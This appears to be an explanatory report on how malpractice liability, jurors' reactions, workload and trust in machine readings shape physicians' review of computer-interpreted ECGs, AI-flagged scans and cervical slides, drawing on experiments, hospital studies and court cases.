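When the AI had also missed the abnormality, jurors sided with the radiologist no more often than when the radiologist had no AI, beyond differences that could be due to chance. Jurors' support for the patient was higher than in the no-AI cases if the AI had found the abnormality, by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13 in the cancer case.

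A physician who wrongly signed off an ECG as "normal" should therefore not expect much sympathy from jurors just because the computer made the same mistake. A physician who overruled the computer's correct reading of "infarct" would probably fare worse than if there had been no computer reading.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's explanation that people often assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". If he is right, jurors might punish a cardiologist less for contradicting an ordinary ECG program, since few people see decades-old technology as magic. Jurors might react more strongly if a lawyer called the same program "artificial intelligence" in her opening statement.

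### What an error rate tells jurors

Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. Support for the patient fell from 50% to 34% when the AI had missed the bleed, and from 73% to 49% when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, support fell by only about 7 and 6 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

Bernstein thinks people sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts AI once they know AI makes mistakes. That explains the effect of the 50% figure well, but the 1% figure makes the AI sound excellent. Participants who heard the 1% figure may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable program missed it.

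Both figures could describe the same program. Suppose 1,000 patients have brain scans and 20 of them have a bleed. The program flags 20 scans, and 10 of those patients have a bleed, so its false discovery rate, the share of its warnings that are wrong, is 50%. It clears the other 980 scans, including those of the other 10 patients with bleeds, so its false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong, is about 1%. A defense lawyer who told the jury that only 1% of the program's negative results were wrong would be accurate but very misleading, because the program missed half of the bleeds.

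The 50% figure is also a questionable excuse, because a warning of a brain bleed that is right half the time is an excellent reason to look at the scan again. In a trial, the patient's lawyer would explain this, but the participants heard only the figure.

Lawyers could use similar statistics about ECGs. A cardiologist who wrongly deleted "anterior infarct" could point out that physicians at Cedars-Sinai deleted it nearly half the time. The patient's expert could reply that they kept it more often than not, and that the figure covers all kinds of patients, not just those with crushing chest pain. A physician who accepted a wrong "normal" could point out that the Massachusetts cardiologists rarely disagreed with such readings. As with the brain scans, the rate of disagreement depends partly on how many patients had anything wrong with them. Jurors would learn more from how often the program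 misses the abnormality in dispute.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In March 2026 Bernstein's team published a further experiment in *Nature Health*, which tested whether it matters at what point the radiologist sees the AI's result. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a news report from The American Journal of Managed Care, describes the case. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician planned to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding in the brain, and first ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The radiologist reported no evidence of a bleed, the patient received the drug, and the bleeding caused irreversible brain damage.

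The 282 participants first read an instruction that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists in the circumstances. They then read one of two versions:

- **Single read:** The radiologist examined the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it.
- **Double read:** The radiologist examined the scan without AI and saw no bleed, then examined it again with the AI's warning and reached the same conclusion.

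In the single-read group, 106 of 142 participants (75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-read group. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

These figures closely match the earlier study, in which 73% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and 56% did when no AI was involved. An independent first reading seems to remove most or all of the increase in verdicts against physicians who contradict the AI, although the new experiment could not confirm this because it had no group without AI.

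Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the study did not investigate why participants were more lenient. The radiologist overruled the machine in both versions, which makes it hard to accept the suggestion in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that jurors may see a single read as "passive deference to the machine". Participants may have given the double-read radiologist credit for the effort of looking twice. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of a second look from the benefit of looking first without AI. A third version, in which the radiologist reads twice after seeing the AI's answer, would help to separate them.

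The patient's lawyer could also argue that the radiologist read the scan twice and missed the bleed both times. Participants did not hear that argument.

A hospital could get the benefit of an independent first reading of ECGs by hiding the computer's printed diagnosis until the physician enters her own, and keeping a record of both. An emergency physician who covers the printed diagnosis herself also reads the tracing independently, but she will struggle to prove it two years later. Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and thinks each practice has to weigh the time against the legal benefit.

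The experiment covers only a physician who wrongly overrules a correct warning. Nobody knows whether an independent first reading would also help a physician if the machine missed the abnormality, as when she confirms an ECG that it wrongly labeled "normal". An independent reading might help by showing that she did not just copy the printout.

In cervical screening, Papnet followed the double-read order because it rechecked slides that a screener had already read. If the screener still called a slide negative after seeing the cells Papnet picked out, jurors might judge her more leniently than the evidence against her would suggest. A laboratory could not easily use the ThinPrep imager for rechecking without losing the time the imager saves.

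### Older experiments with decision aids

The most realistic experiment found that a physician's use of a diagnostic aid had no effect on verdicts. For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent a DVD of a malpractice trial to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. The defendant had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis, and in some versions he used a diagnostic aid. Jurors were more likely to side with him if his decision matched the symptoms. Among the jurors who found him liable, however, those who saw him go against the aid's recommendation wanted a harsher punishment.

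An earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), apparently describes the same experiment but reports a different result. The 655 people who returned usable answers were significantly more likely to find against a physician who ignored the aid when it indicated appendicitis. The abstract of the published article does not repeat this finding. The later version deserves more weight, but the experiment is not strong evidence either way. The aid was also a simple score based on the patient's symptoms, not a machine's reading of an image.

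In *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to judge physicians whose patients had bad outcomes. The physicians had agreed with a computer aid, followed it against their own opinion, defied it or not used one. Participants assigned less fault to physicians who agreed with the aid or followed it, and blamed those who defied it about as much as those who had no aid. Bernstein found nearly the reverse, that agreeing with the AI did not clearly help the physician and contradicting it hurt.

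Experiments have produced mixed results on whether using a machine raises or lowers a physician's overall risk of liability. They show more consistently that, after a bad outcome, jurors judge a physician more harshly for rejecting the machine's reading than for following it. For ECGs, the second comparison matters more because most tracings come with a machine reading whether or not the physician wants one.

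Pezzo and Pezzo's result for physicians who followed the aid against their own opinion is troubling. It suggests that jurors might be somewhat lenient toward a cardiologist who thought a tracing was abnormal but signed "normal" because the machine had labeled it that way. Jurors would probably be much less lenient in a real trial, where the patient's lawyer could ask her under oath why she signed a report she did not believe.

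### Jurors who blame the machine

Some people want to blame the machine itself, which cannot be sued. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 online participants accounts of harm involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping and a weight-loss plan. When participants divided the fault, 36% assigned some to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

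With an ECG, the user is the physician and the patient has usually done nothing wrong, so jurors who are angry at the program may well shift the blame to the physician who signed its reading. They could also shift it to the hospital or the device maker, but the study did not test a medical case with all of these defendants. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) summarizes surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

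Hospitals may also face more anger. The Institute of Metabolic Science at the University of Cambridge reports research in which people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action if an adverse event involved AI than if it involved only a human physician. The reaction was weaker when they saw that physicians were actively involved in working with the AI. A hospital would find it hard to show this involvement if it let "normal" ECGs go unread by physicians.

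### From an online story to a jury room

Most of these experiments tell participants the answers to questions that lawyers would dispute in court. Bernstein's participants knew that the bleed was real and whether the AI had been right about it. In an ECG case, the experts may disagree about whether the tracing was abnormal, as the two New Zealand experts did. The penalty for contradicting the machine is therefore most relevant when no one seriously disputes the abnormality by the time of trial, as in the $6 million case.

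The percentages are not reliable forecasts of real verdicts. American physicians win most malpractice cases that reach a jury, yet more than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when no AI was involved. Real jurors hear days of testimony about the patient, the physician and the medicine, so a single fact about a machine may matter less to them. They may also misunderstand that fact, and a court cannot discard the votes of confused jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues, by contrast, kept only 1,202 of the 2,291 people in their American sample after removing those who did not finish or failed attention checks.

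None of these studies appears to have had participants deliberate, and deliberation could either correct a bias or magnify it. Suppose juries of 12, chosen at random, voted on the first ballot as Bernstein's participants did in the brain bleed case. At least seven jurors would side with the patient in about 56% of juries if no AI was involved, and in about 92% if the AI found the bleed. First-ballot majorities usually prevail, so a moderate change in individual opinions could have a large effect on verdicts.

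Jurors' likely reactions also affect cases that settle before trial because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, parties negotiate according to what they expect a jury to do. If a hospital's lawyers believe that jurors punish physicians who overrule a correct machine, they will probably offer the patient more, even if a jury would have paid little attention to the printout.

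## Does liability make physicians review more carefully, or only sign?

Lawyers and economists usually expect liability to make people careful. A cardiologist who knows that a missed heart attack could lead to a lawsuit has a reason to study each tracing before she signs the report. She may also practice defensive review, ordering extra tests and hedging her reports. But the threat of a lawsuit could also do little more than get reports signed, because a hospital can easily see whether she signed a report but not how carefully she studied the tracing. If she leaves a report unsigned, someone will phone her about it. If she signs it without studying the tracing, probably nothing will happen, because the machine is usually right and few patients harmed by a wrong reading ever sue.

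Liability could also lead a physician to do both, depending on what the machine prints. If it prints a false alarm, leaving it in the report takes no time and feels safe, since nobody can later accuse her of deleting a warning. If it prints "normal", signing is still quickest, but fear of a lawsuit gives her a reason to look harder.

Some general evidence supports the idea that physicians review more carefully when they fear liability. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a paper about AI tools that explain their output, cites earlier research in which physicians who perceived a legal risk changed which tests they ordered and how often they referred patients to specialists. But a physician can show a jury the record of an extra test, and there is usually no such record of an extra minute spent on an ECG. Liability might therefore lead to more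 blood tests without improving over-reads.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right and whether the physician follows it. They concluded that a physician faces liability only if she departs from the standard of care and the patient is injured as a result. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that they therefore thought the "safest" use of AI was as a "confirmatory tool" that supports what the physician would have done anyway. They saw this incentive as a drawback, because physicians might reject unusual advice that would have helped the patient.

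This argument fits treatment better than ECG reading. A physician can look up a drug's standard dose, so she knows which decision the law protects. A tracing has no such safe answer, because standard care is a competent reading, not a particular finding such as "normal" or "infarct". The safest approach under this argument is therefore to read the tracing first and then use the printout as a check. That would be good for patients, but it depends on the physician expecting someone to find out whether she read the tracing.

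### What a careful look is worth to the physician

Suppose 1 ECG in 1,000 has a machine error that will harm the patient if nobody corrects it, and careful review catches half of these errors. One missed error in 50 leads to a paid claim, and a claim costs $400,000. The saving in expected liability from careful review is then:

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/50 × $400,000 = $4 per ECG

These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the incentive works. Harmful errors are certainly much rarer than errors in general. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) reports an error in about 39% of 526 automatic readings, but a slightly wrong description of a harmless variation rarely hurts anyone.

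If careful review takes an extra 30 seconds and the physician values her time at $240 an hour, the extra time costs her $2 and saves her $4. Careful review is therefore worthwhile for her unless her time is worth more than $480 an hour.

Insurance weakens this incentive. Suppose the insurer bears 90% of the cost of a claim, and the physician bears the rest through higher premiums and days spent with lawyers. Careful review then saves the insurer $3.60 and the physician 40 cents, which is worth 30 seconds of her time only if she values it at less than $48 an hour. The insurer could pass on some of its savings as a discount for careful over-reading, but ProAssurance's newsletter for agents mentioned no such discount.

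The incentive also depends heavily on the patient:

| Situation | Expected liability saved per ECG |
|---|---|
| Basic example, physician pays her own claims | $4.00 |
| Same, but insurance covers 90% | $0.40 |
| Patient with crushing chest pain, harmful error in 1 of 50 ECGs, no insurance | $80.00 |
| Healthy 25-year-old, harmful error in 1 of 100,000 ECGs, no insurance | $0.04 |

Liability gives a physician much more reason to study the ECG of someone with chest pain than a routine tracing. This is a sensible way to divide her attention if she knows which patients have chest pain, as a treating clinician does. But a cardiologist confirming a batch of tracings the next morning may know little more than each patient's age and sex.

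Workload limits what any incentive can achieve. Suppose 60 tracings are waiting, and a quick look takes 10 seconds while a careful one takes 40. Reading them all carefully would take 40 minutes. If the physician has only 15, she can give a careful look to ten patients with chest pain and a quick look to the other 50. She still wouldn't have time to read them all carefully if the threat of lawsuits grew, although the hospital might hire someone to help.

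If the physician is paid for each reading, the effect of liability depends on whether she has more tracings to read. At an assumed $8 per ECG, a physician who never runs out of tracings would earn $2,880 an hour from quick looks and $720 from careful ones. Each careful look costs her $24, because she could have signed three more tracings in the extra 30 seconds. No plausible change in the $4 figure would outweigh that loss, except for very high-risk patients. But if she has a fixed batch of 60, she earns $480 either way, and careful reading takes only an extra half hour. A salaried physician with the same batch has the same incentive.

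Dai and Singh (2021) built a formal model of how payment and potential liability together affect a physician's decision to use an assistive AI system. Most ECGs already come with a machine reading, so the physician decides only how much time to spend reviewing it.

A physician could also easily practice for a decade without learning from experience whether careful review reduces her claims. Under the same assumptions, a physician who signs 10,000 ECGs a year without looking at any would face one paid claim every five years on average, and one who studies every tracing would face one every ten years. A hospital that handles 100,000 ECGs a year and pays its physicians' claims would save $400,000 a year through careful review, and it would notice the difference much sooner.

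Most of the harm never leads to a claim, which is a larger problem. If every missed error in the example causes $400,000 of harm, careful review prevents $200 of harm per ECG. But it lowers the physician's expected liability by only $4, because 49 of every 50 missed errors lead to no payment. Even without insurance, malpractice law would give her much less reason to be careful than the danger to patients justifies.

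### How often physicians accept wrong ECG readings

Wrong machine readings often end up in physicians' reports. This would happen if physicians signed without looking, but it can also happen when a physician reads the tracing and is misled by the printout, or independently makes the same mistake as the machine.

Randomized trials can separate the printout's influence from the difficulty of the tracing. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 2003 trial by Tsai and colleagues. Thirty residents (doctors training in a specialty) read 23 ECGs, some with the computer's interpretation and some without.

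| Computer's interpretation | Residents correct with it | Residents correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 53% |
| Wrong | 48% | 57% |

A wrong printout reduced residents' accuracy by 9 percentage points. But residents who read the same tracings without the printout still misread 43% of them, so the printout probably didn't cause most of the mistakes made by those who saw it. Trusting the printout can also be reasonable, because the table shows that a correct one raised accuracy by 15 points. At those rates, these residents would do better with the computer as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time.

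Lindow and colleagues also describe an older study by Hillson and colleagues that used simulated cases. The computer's interpretation shortened primary care physicians' reading time by 25% and made them more accurate overall. But on two tracings where the computer got the rhythm wrong, only 24% and 10% of the physicians corrected it.

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave 105 residents the same case and ECG. Some copies of the ECG included a false computer reading of acute ischemia, and the others had no computer reading. The false reading did not significantly change how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who independently thought the ECG showed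 ischemia, the figures were 54% and 25%.

The over-read is not a complete safeguard. A treating clinician can read the tracing herself, reach the conclusion she would have reached anyway, and still treat the patient more aggressively because the machine seemed to agree. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The largest of these experiments collected 9,000 readings. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues asked 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties at a Czech hospital to read the same 100 tracings three times, about four weeks apart. The fellows read them once with no suggested diagnosis, once with a single suggestion that was deliberately wrong for half of the tracings, and once with four suggestions they had to choose from. The cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong single suggestions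 and the others accepted 42.3%, but this difference could be due to chance.

The fellows accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions while working with no time limit, no fee for each tracing, no lawsuit to avoid, and no real patient depending on their answers. Trust in the machine and limited skill together seem enough to produce many of the mistakes that people might otherwise blame on rushed or careless signing.

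Participants did better when they had four suggestions, perhaps because having to choose made them look at the ECG. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because one of the four suggestions was always correct and everyone did this stage last. If the explanation is right, printing several suggestions might improve accuracy more than increasing the threat of lawsuits.

### Uncorrected errors in real patients

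The best-known study of ordinary practice concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), Bogun, Anh and colleagues re-read 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labeled as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 (19%). These 442 ECGs came from 382 patients.

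The physician who ordered the ECG failed to correct the error for 92 of those 382 patients (24%). Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm. Ninety had unnecessary tests, and 43 were diagnosed with intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the false reading.

Counting tests is a bad way to measure defensive review. Bogun and colleagues attribute the unnecessary tests in the 90 patients to a wrong reading that nobody corrected, but a researcher who looked only at the bills might have concluded that physicians ordered the tests to protect themselves from liability.

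Lindow and colleagues did a similar study in Swedish primary care. In the first half of 2016, the computer reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, on the ECGs of 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. The primary care physician's own interpretation was available for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of those (47%) the physician had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they didn't need, though the researchers found no major bleeding in their records.

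Swedish physicians accepted nearly twice as many errors as the American physicians in Bogun's study. They may have had less to fear from lawsuits, since Sweden compensates injured patients without requiring proof of fault, as a doctor quoted by Reilly points out. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of liability, because the Swedish physicians worked in primary care and the Americans in a hospital, and the two groups used different software more than a decade apart. In nine of the Swedish cases, the physician asked a cardiologist to interpret the ECG, and the diagnosis was corrected every time. This suggests that expertise matters a great deal, whatever the liability rule.

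A later study of 24,123 consecutive tracings, published in 2019 by emergency physician Stephen Smith and colleagues, found a similar proportion of uncorrected errors. When a conventional program was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the physician's over-read was correct only 62% of the time. Smith takes this to mean that the program's mistakes misled the physicians. He may be right, but tracings that a program misreads are often hard for people too, and the result doesn't show how the same physicians would have read them without the program's interpretation.

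The confirming physician may be more susceptible to the computer's errors than the treating clinician. According to Emergency Medicine Cases, an educational site for emergency physicians, cardiologists who over-read ECGs without being involved in the patient's care are more likely to accept the computer's interpretation, and are less accurate as a result. Incentives would predict this, since these cardiologists know less about which patients are at risk. But it could also happen when they review carefully, because they lack the information needed to notice that "normal" doesn't fit the patient.

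The records from Cedars-Sinai, by contrast, show little sign of defensive review. Chiu and colleagues found that physicians, in the reports they changed, deleted ischemia-related terms 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. A physician who mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would leave a warning of ischemia alone, or add one when in doubt. The program may have produced so many false alarms that even a nervous physician deleted them. Still, the physicians were willing to sign reports that contradicted a warning.

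The share of reports that physicians changed also varied with experience: 24.7% for those with less than 15 years, 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years, and 28.4% for those with more than 36. Junior physicians presumably fear lawsuits at least as much as their seniors, so fear alone doesn't explain this pattern. They may have been less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the machine.

### What a three-second signature means

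An expert can sign quickly without neglecting the tracing. Ken Grauer, a longtime teacher of ECG interpretation, described his own practice in a comment on *A middle-aged woman with chest pain and a "normal" ECG in triage* (2017), a post on Smith's blog. If the computer read a tracing as normal and he agreed, he needed "no more than 3 seconds" to look it over and sign. He said the computer had tripled his speed on simpler tracings because he no longer had to measure the heart rate and intervals himself.

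Grauer added that he could do this only after reading many ECGs for more than 20 years. He advised most other readers to cover the printout until they had finished their own interpretation. This is also good legal strategy, at least if the reader can prove she followed it, because mock jurors in the study Penn State describes were more lenient when a radiologist had read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

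The case in the post shows the danger of not looking at all. The computer called the patient's ECG normal, and nobody showed it to a physician. She collapsed in triage because a major coronary artery was completely blocked, but staff resuscitated her and she survived without brain damage. Grauer thought the tracing looked abnormal at first sight. He might have caught the error in three seconds, while a resident might have studied the tracing for a minute and agreed with the computer.

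A log entry of three seconds can't show whether an expert read the tracing quickly or only signed the report. Many entries together are more useful. If a cardiologist spends three seconds on every tracing, including the complicated ones, or never changes a computer reading in 5,000 reports, she would have trouble persuading a jury that she was simply a fast reader.

The clearest documented example of physicians signing as a formality comes from a billing-fraud case in radiology, which involved no machine reading or malpractice suit. In March 2024 the Radiology Group, an Atlanta company that read scans remotely, and its chief executive agreed to pay $3.1 million to settle the claims. According to *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, contractors in India who were not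 licensed to practice medicine in the United States examined the images and drafted reports. American radiologists were supposed to review the images independently before signing, but the government alleged that some merely "rubber stamped" the drafts.

The company admitted many of the facts in the *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2024), which a federal judge approved. One radiologist signed more than 100,000 reports between April 2013 and July 2019, and often approved reports on CT scans in under 30 seconds. In December 2017, the radiologist approved a report on a scan of the abdomen and pelvis in less than 16 seconds. A CT scan can contain from 50 to more than 1,000 images. Even with 50 images, the radiologist would have had about a third of a second per image and no time to read the draft.

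The company knew about this. It began tracking review times in 2017, described this radiologist's times as "notably short", and asked for "more realistic" ones that October. The radiologist gave the 16-second approval two months later. Clients also complained repeatedly that the radiologist had failed to mark critical findings.

Throughout this period, the radiologist was responsible for every signed report and could presumably have been sued over any of them. Evidently, neither that threat nor a warning from the employer led to careful review, at least while the employer kept accepting and billing for the reports. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution notes that the settlement did not resolve whether any patients were misdiagnosed.

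Billing law can apply to conduct like this because the government only has to show that someone knowingly charged for work nobody did, not that a patient was injured. The $3.1 million comes to about $31 for each report the radiologist signed, although the settlement also covered other conduct, such as naming the wrong physician on claims. That amount is several times the $4 of malpractice liability in the earlier example, and it doesn't depend on whether the draft was right.

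The same reasoning could apply to ECGs. Reed Smith, a law firm, warns that billing for reports a radiologist has merely "signed off on" could attract scrutiny, because Medicare pays for a real interpretation. A cardiologist who bills Medicare for hundreds of ECGs she never opened would face a similar accusation, except that she would have relied on a computer instead of contractors. But spending three seconds on a one-page ECG is much easier to defend than spending 16 seconds on a CT scan, so prosecutors would probably need evidence that she hadn't looked at all.

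### Did lawsuits make cytology reports more cautious?

Defensive review should be easier to find in cervical screening. A screener who is unsure about a slide can report atypical cells of undetermined significance, and the woman will usually have another test. Such a report protects the laboratory and places little burden on it, while the woman bears the worry and inconvenience.

After the High Court's ruling in *Morrissey*, many people predicted this kind of caution. Medical bodies warned of unnecessary tests and procedures, according to Reilly. The Irish Times reported that Michael Cush, the barrister for Quest, said laboratories reported about 90% of slides as negative, and that this rate would fall if screeners needed absolute confidence in every negative result.

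If negative results fell from 90% to 85% at a laboratory that reads 18,000 slides a year, 900 more women would get a result that wasn't negative. But neither Cush nor the medical bodies offered a measurement of the fall. Both also had an interest, since Cush was arguing for a company that wanted the ruling overturned and the medical bodies' members could be sued.

Chief Justice Clarke's reply about British screening, reported in The Irish Times' *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed*, included no measurement of extra referrals either. Marie Culliton of the Academy of Clinical Science and Laboratory Medicine gave Reilly a better reason to expect little change. She said Irish screeners already wouldn't report a smear as negative if they had any doubt, and laboratories passed difficult slides among colleagues until they agreed. If so, screeners were already doing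 what the ruling required, although fear could still make them doubt more slides.

The number of claims rose. By March 19, 2020, the Irish State Claims Agency was handling 165 active claims over alleged misreporting of cervical tests, including 25 from family members for psychological injury. It had 14 over breast screening and none over bowel screening. These figures don't show whether screeners responded to the claims by examining slides more carefully, calling more of them doubtful, or leaving the job.

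There seem to be no good measurements of the response to *Morrissey*. No published study appears to show that it changed the share of equivocal reports, the number of referrals or the rate of false positives, or that it drove any laboratory out of screening. American laboratories faced a much longer period of Pap litigation, but the claim that lawsuits increased the number of equivocal reports there also rests mainly on the opinions of people in the field. Laboratories changed their reporting terms, slides and equipment during the same years, so a rise in equivocal results would be weak evidence that lawsuits caused it.

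Another change makes the comparison especially difficult in Ireland. On March 30, 2020, CervicalCheck began testing every sample first for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, so screeners mainly examine slides from women who have the virus. Suppose 10 of 100 screened women have abnormal-looking cells. If screeners examine everyone's slides, 90% are negative. If they examine only slides from the 15 women with HPV, and eight of those women have abnormal-looking cells, 47% are negative, even though no screener has become more cautious. The program was also suspended that spring because of Covid-19.

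That leaves about 11 months between the High Court's ruling and the switch to HPV testing. A researcher could compare Quest's reports on Irish slides before and during those months with its reports on American slides, which the ruling didn't affect. If only the Irish reports became more cautious, the likely reason would be the ruling or the publicity around it.

The researcher would also need to know what happened to the women. Suppose the laboratory with 18,000 slides called back 1,800 women each year before the ruling and found precancerous changes in 180 of them. If it called back another 900 a year after the ruling and found 90 more cases, the screeners had probably started to see things they used to miss. If it found only three more cases among the extra 900 women, the screeners were mostly protecting themselves, even though negative reports would have fallen by the same amount.

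### Has anyone isolated the effect of liability?

None of these studies separates the effect of liability from those of workload, payment and trust in the machine. The ECG experiments vary the printout, but the legal risk is the same for all participants and usually close to zero. The hospital studies record what physicians did under real legal pressure, but those physicians all worked under much the same law, so the studies can't compare how physicians review under different liability rules.

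Newer experiments isolate trust better. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician made a decision, received a diagnostic result and then decided again. The researchers randomly presented the result as either an AI prediction or an ordinary dipstick test, with the same accuracy either way, so any difference in how much physicians relied on it must come from the label. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two other experiments in which doctors relied on an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence, even when the treatment did nothing.

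Researchers could test the effect of liability the same way. They would give physicians identical ECGs and printouts, and randomly tell some that they could be personally liable for a missed finding and others that the hospital would bear all the cost. They would record how long each physician looked, how many machine errors she caught and how many false warnings she left in place. Physicians should catch more errors if legal risk makes them careful, and mainly leave more false warnings in place if it makes them defensive.

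A real change in the law would be more convincing evidence than an experiment with pretend liability. Suppose one state limits physicians' liability and its neighbor doesn't, while a hospital chain in both states keeps the same software, staffing and pay. Researchers could use the chain's records to check whether its physicians in the first state began to spend less time on tracings. Independent readers would also need to re-read a random sample, because faster signing might only mean that the physicians had stopped wasting time on normal ECGs.

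A hospital could test whether its physicians actually review the tracings by adding a few old ones with known machine errors to each batch and counting how many the physicians correct. The old tracings would be marked so that they never enter a patient's chart. The results might count against the hospital if a patient's lawyer obtained them, which gives hospitals a legal reason not to run the test.

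## Should the rule change when machines read better than physicians?

The usual argument for making a physician responsible for the final report is that she reads better than the machine. For some tasks this is no longer clearly true. If the machine reads better, a physician who overrules it may harm more patients than she helps, and fear of liability could encourage her to change readings she should leave alone.

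### Which tasks does AI do better?

Researchers have mostly tested AI on one urgent task, spotting a blocked coronary artery on the ECG of someone with chest pain. A heart attack caused by such a blockage is an occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI). Many OMIs don't produce enough ST elevation to count as a STEMI, so physicians who look only for STEMI miss them. The Slovak company Powerful Medical trained a neural network, Queen of Hearts, to detect OMI using more than 18,000 ECGs matched with angiogram results.

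Three studies compared versions of this software with physicians. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* summarizes the largest, by Herman and colleagues. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues, 2026) used tracings that emergency physicians had sent to a cardiologist in Lausanne because they were unsure. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) used tracings from patients whom doctors had referred for an emergency angiogram.

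| Tracings | Physicians | Occlusions found, AI | Occlusions found, physicians | False alarms, AI | False alarms, physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,254, from 2,222 patients | ECG specialists | 80.6% | 73.0% | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| 33 difficult ones | Three cardiologists, separately | 100% | 62%, 85%, 62% | 40% | 30%, 50%, 45% |
| 36 | Five emergency specialists, by majority vote | 95.8% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

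(False alarms are a share of the patients without an occlusion.)

The software found more occlusions in every study, but it usually raised more false alarms too. At the rates in the largest study, it would find about 16 more occlusions than the specialists per 1,000 patients and raise about 16 more false alarms. Both would therefore be about 91% accurate, but the software's mistakes are probably less harmful, because missing a blocked artery is usually worse than doing an unnecessary angiogram.

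The two small studies are weaker evidence. Zimmerli and colleagues used only tracings that had already puzzled doctors, so the cardiologists were likely to do badly, and they knew nothing about the patients. In the study by Akar and colleagues, the software was right on 86% of tracings and the specialists on 75%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The software found far fewer occlusions in ordinary emergency departments. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on the ECGs of 24,511 Swedish patients with chest pain, 467 of whom had an occlusion. The software found 52% of the occlusions, compared with 32% for a conventional ECG program and 23% for the standard STEMI criteria. Ambulances had already taken many of the most obvious cases straight to specialist units. The study did not include physicians'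 readings, so it does not show whether doctors would have done better or worse.

Another study covered 1,032 American patients whose doctors had called in a team for an emergency angiogram. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, AI would have raised the share of true cases detected from 71% to 92% and cut false activations from 41.8% to 7.9%. This comparison favors the AI because it counts the doctors' false activations but leaves out patients whom the AI might have flagged and doctors had rightly left alone. A randomized trial would be better evidence. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes one in Turkey, with a planned 6,000 patients, that will measure deaths and readmissions over a year.

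AI can also find things on an ECG that cardiologists don't normally look for. EchoNext, developed at Columbia University, uses an ECG to predict whether a patient has structural heart disease, which is normally diagnosed by ultrasound. It scored 77% on a sample of 3,200 ECGs, against 64% for cardiologists, TechTarget reports. Cardiologists who saw its risk score improved only to 69%, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*, so on average they would have done better by copying its predictions.

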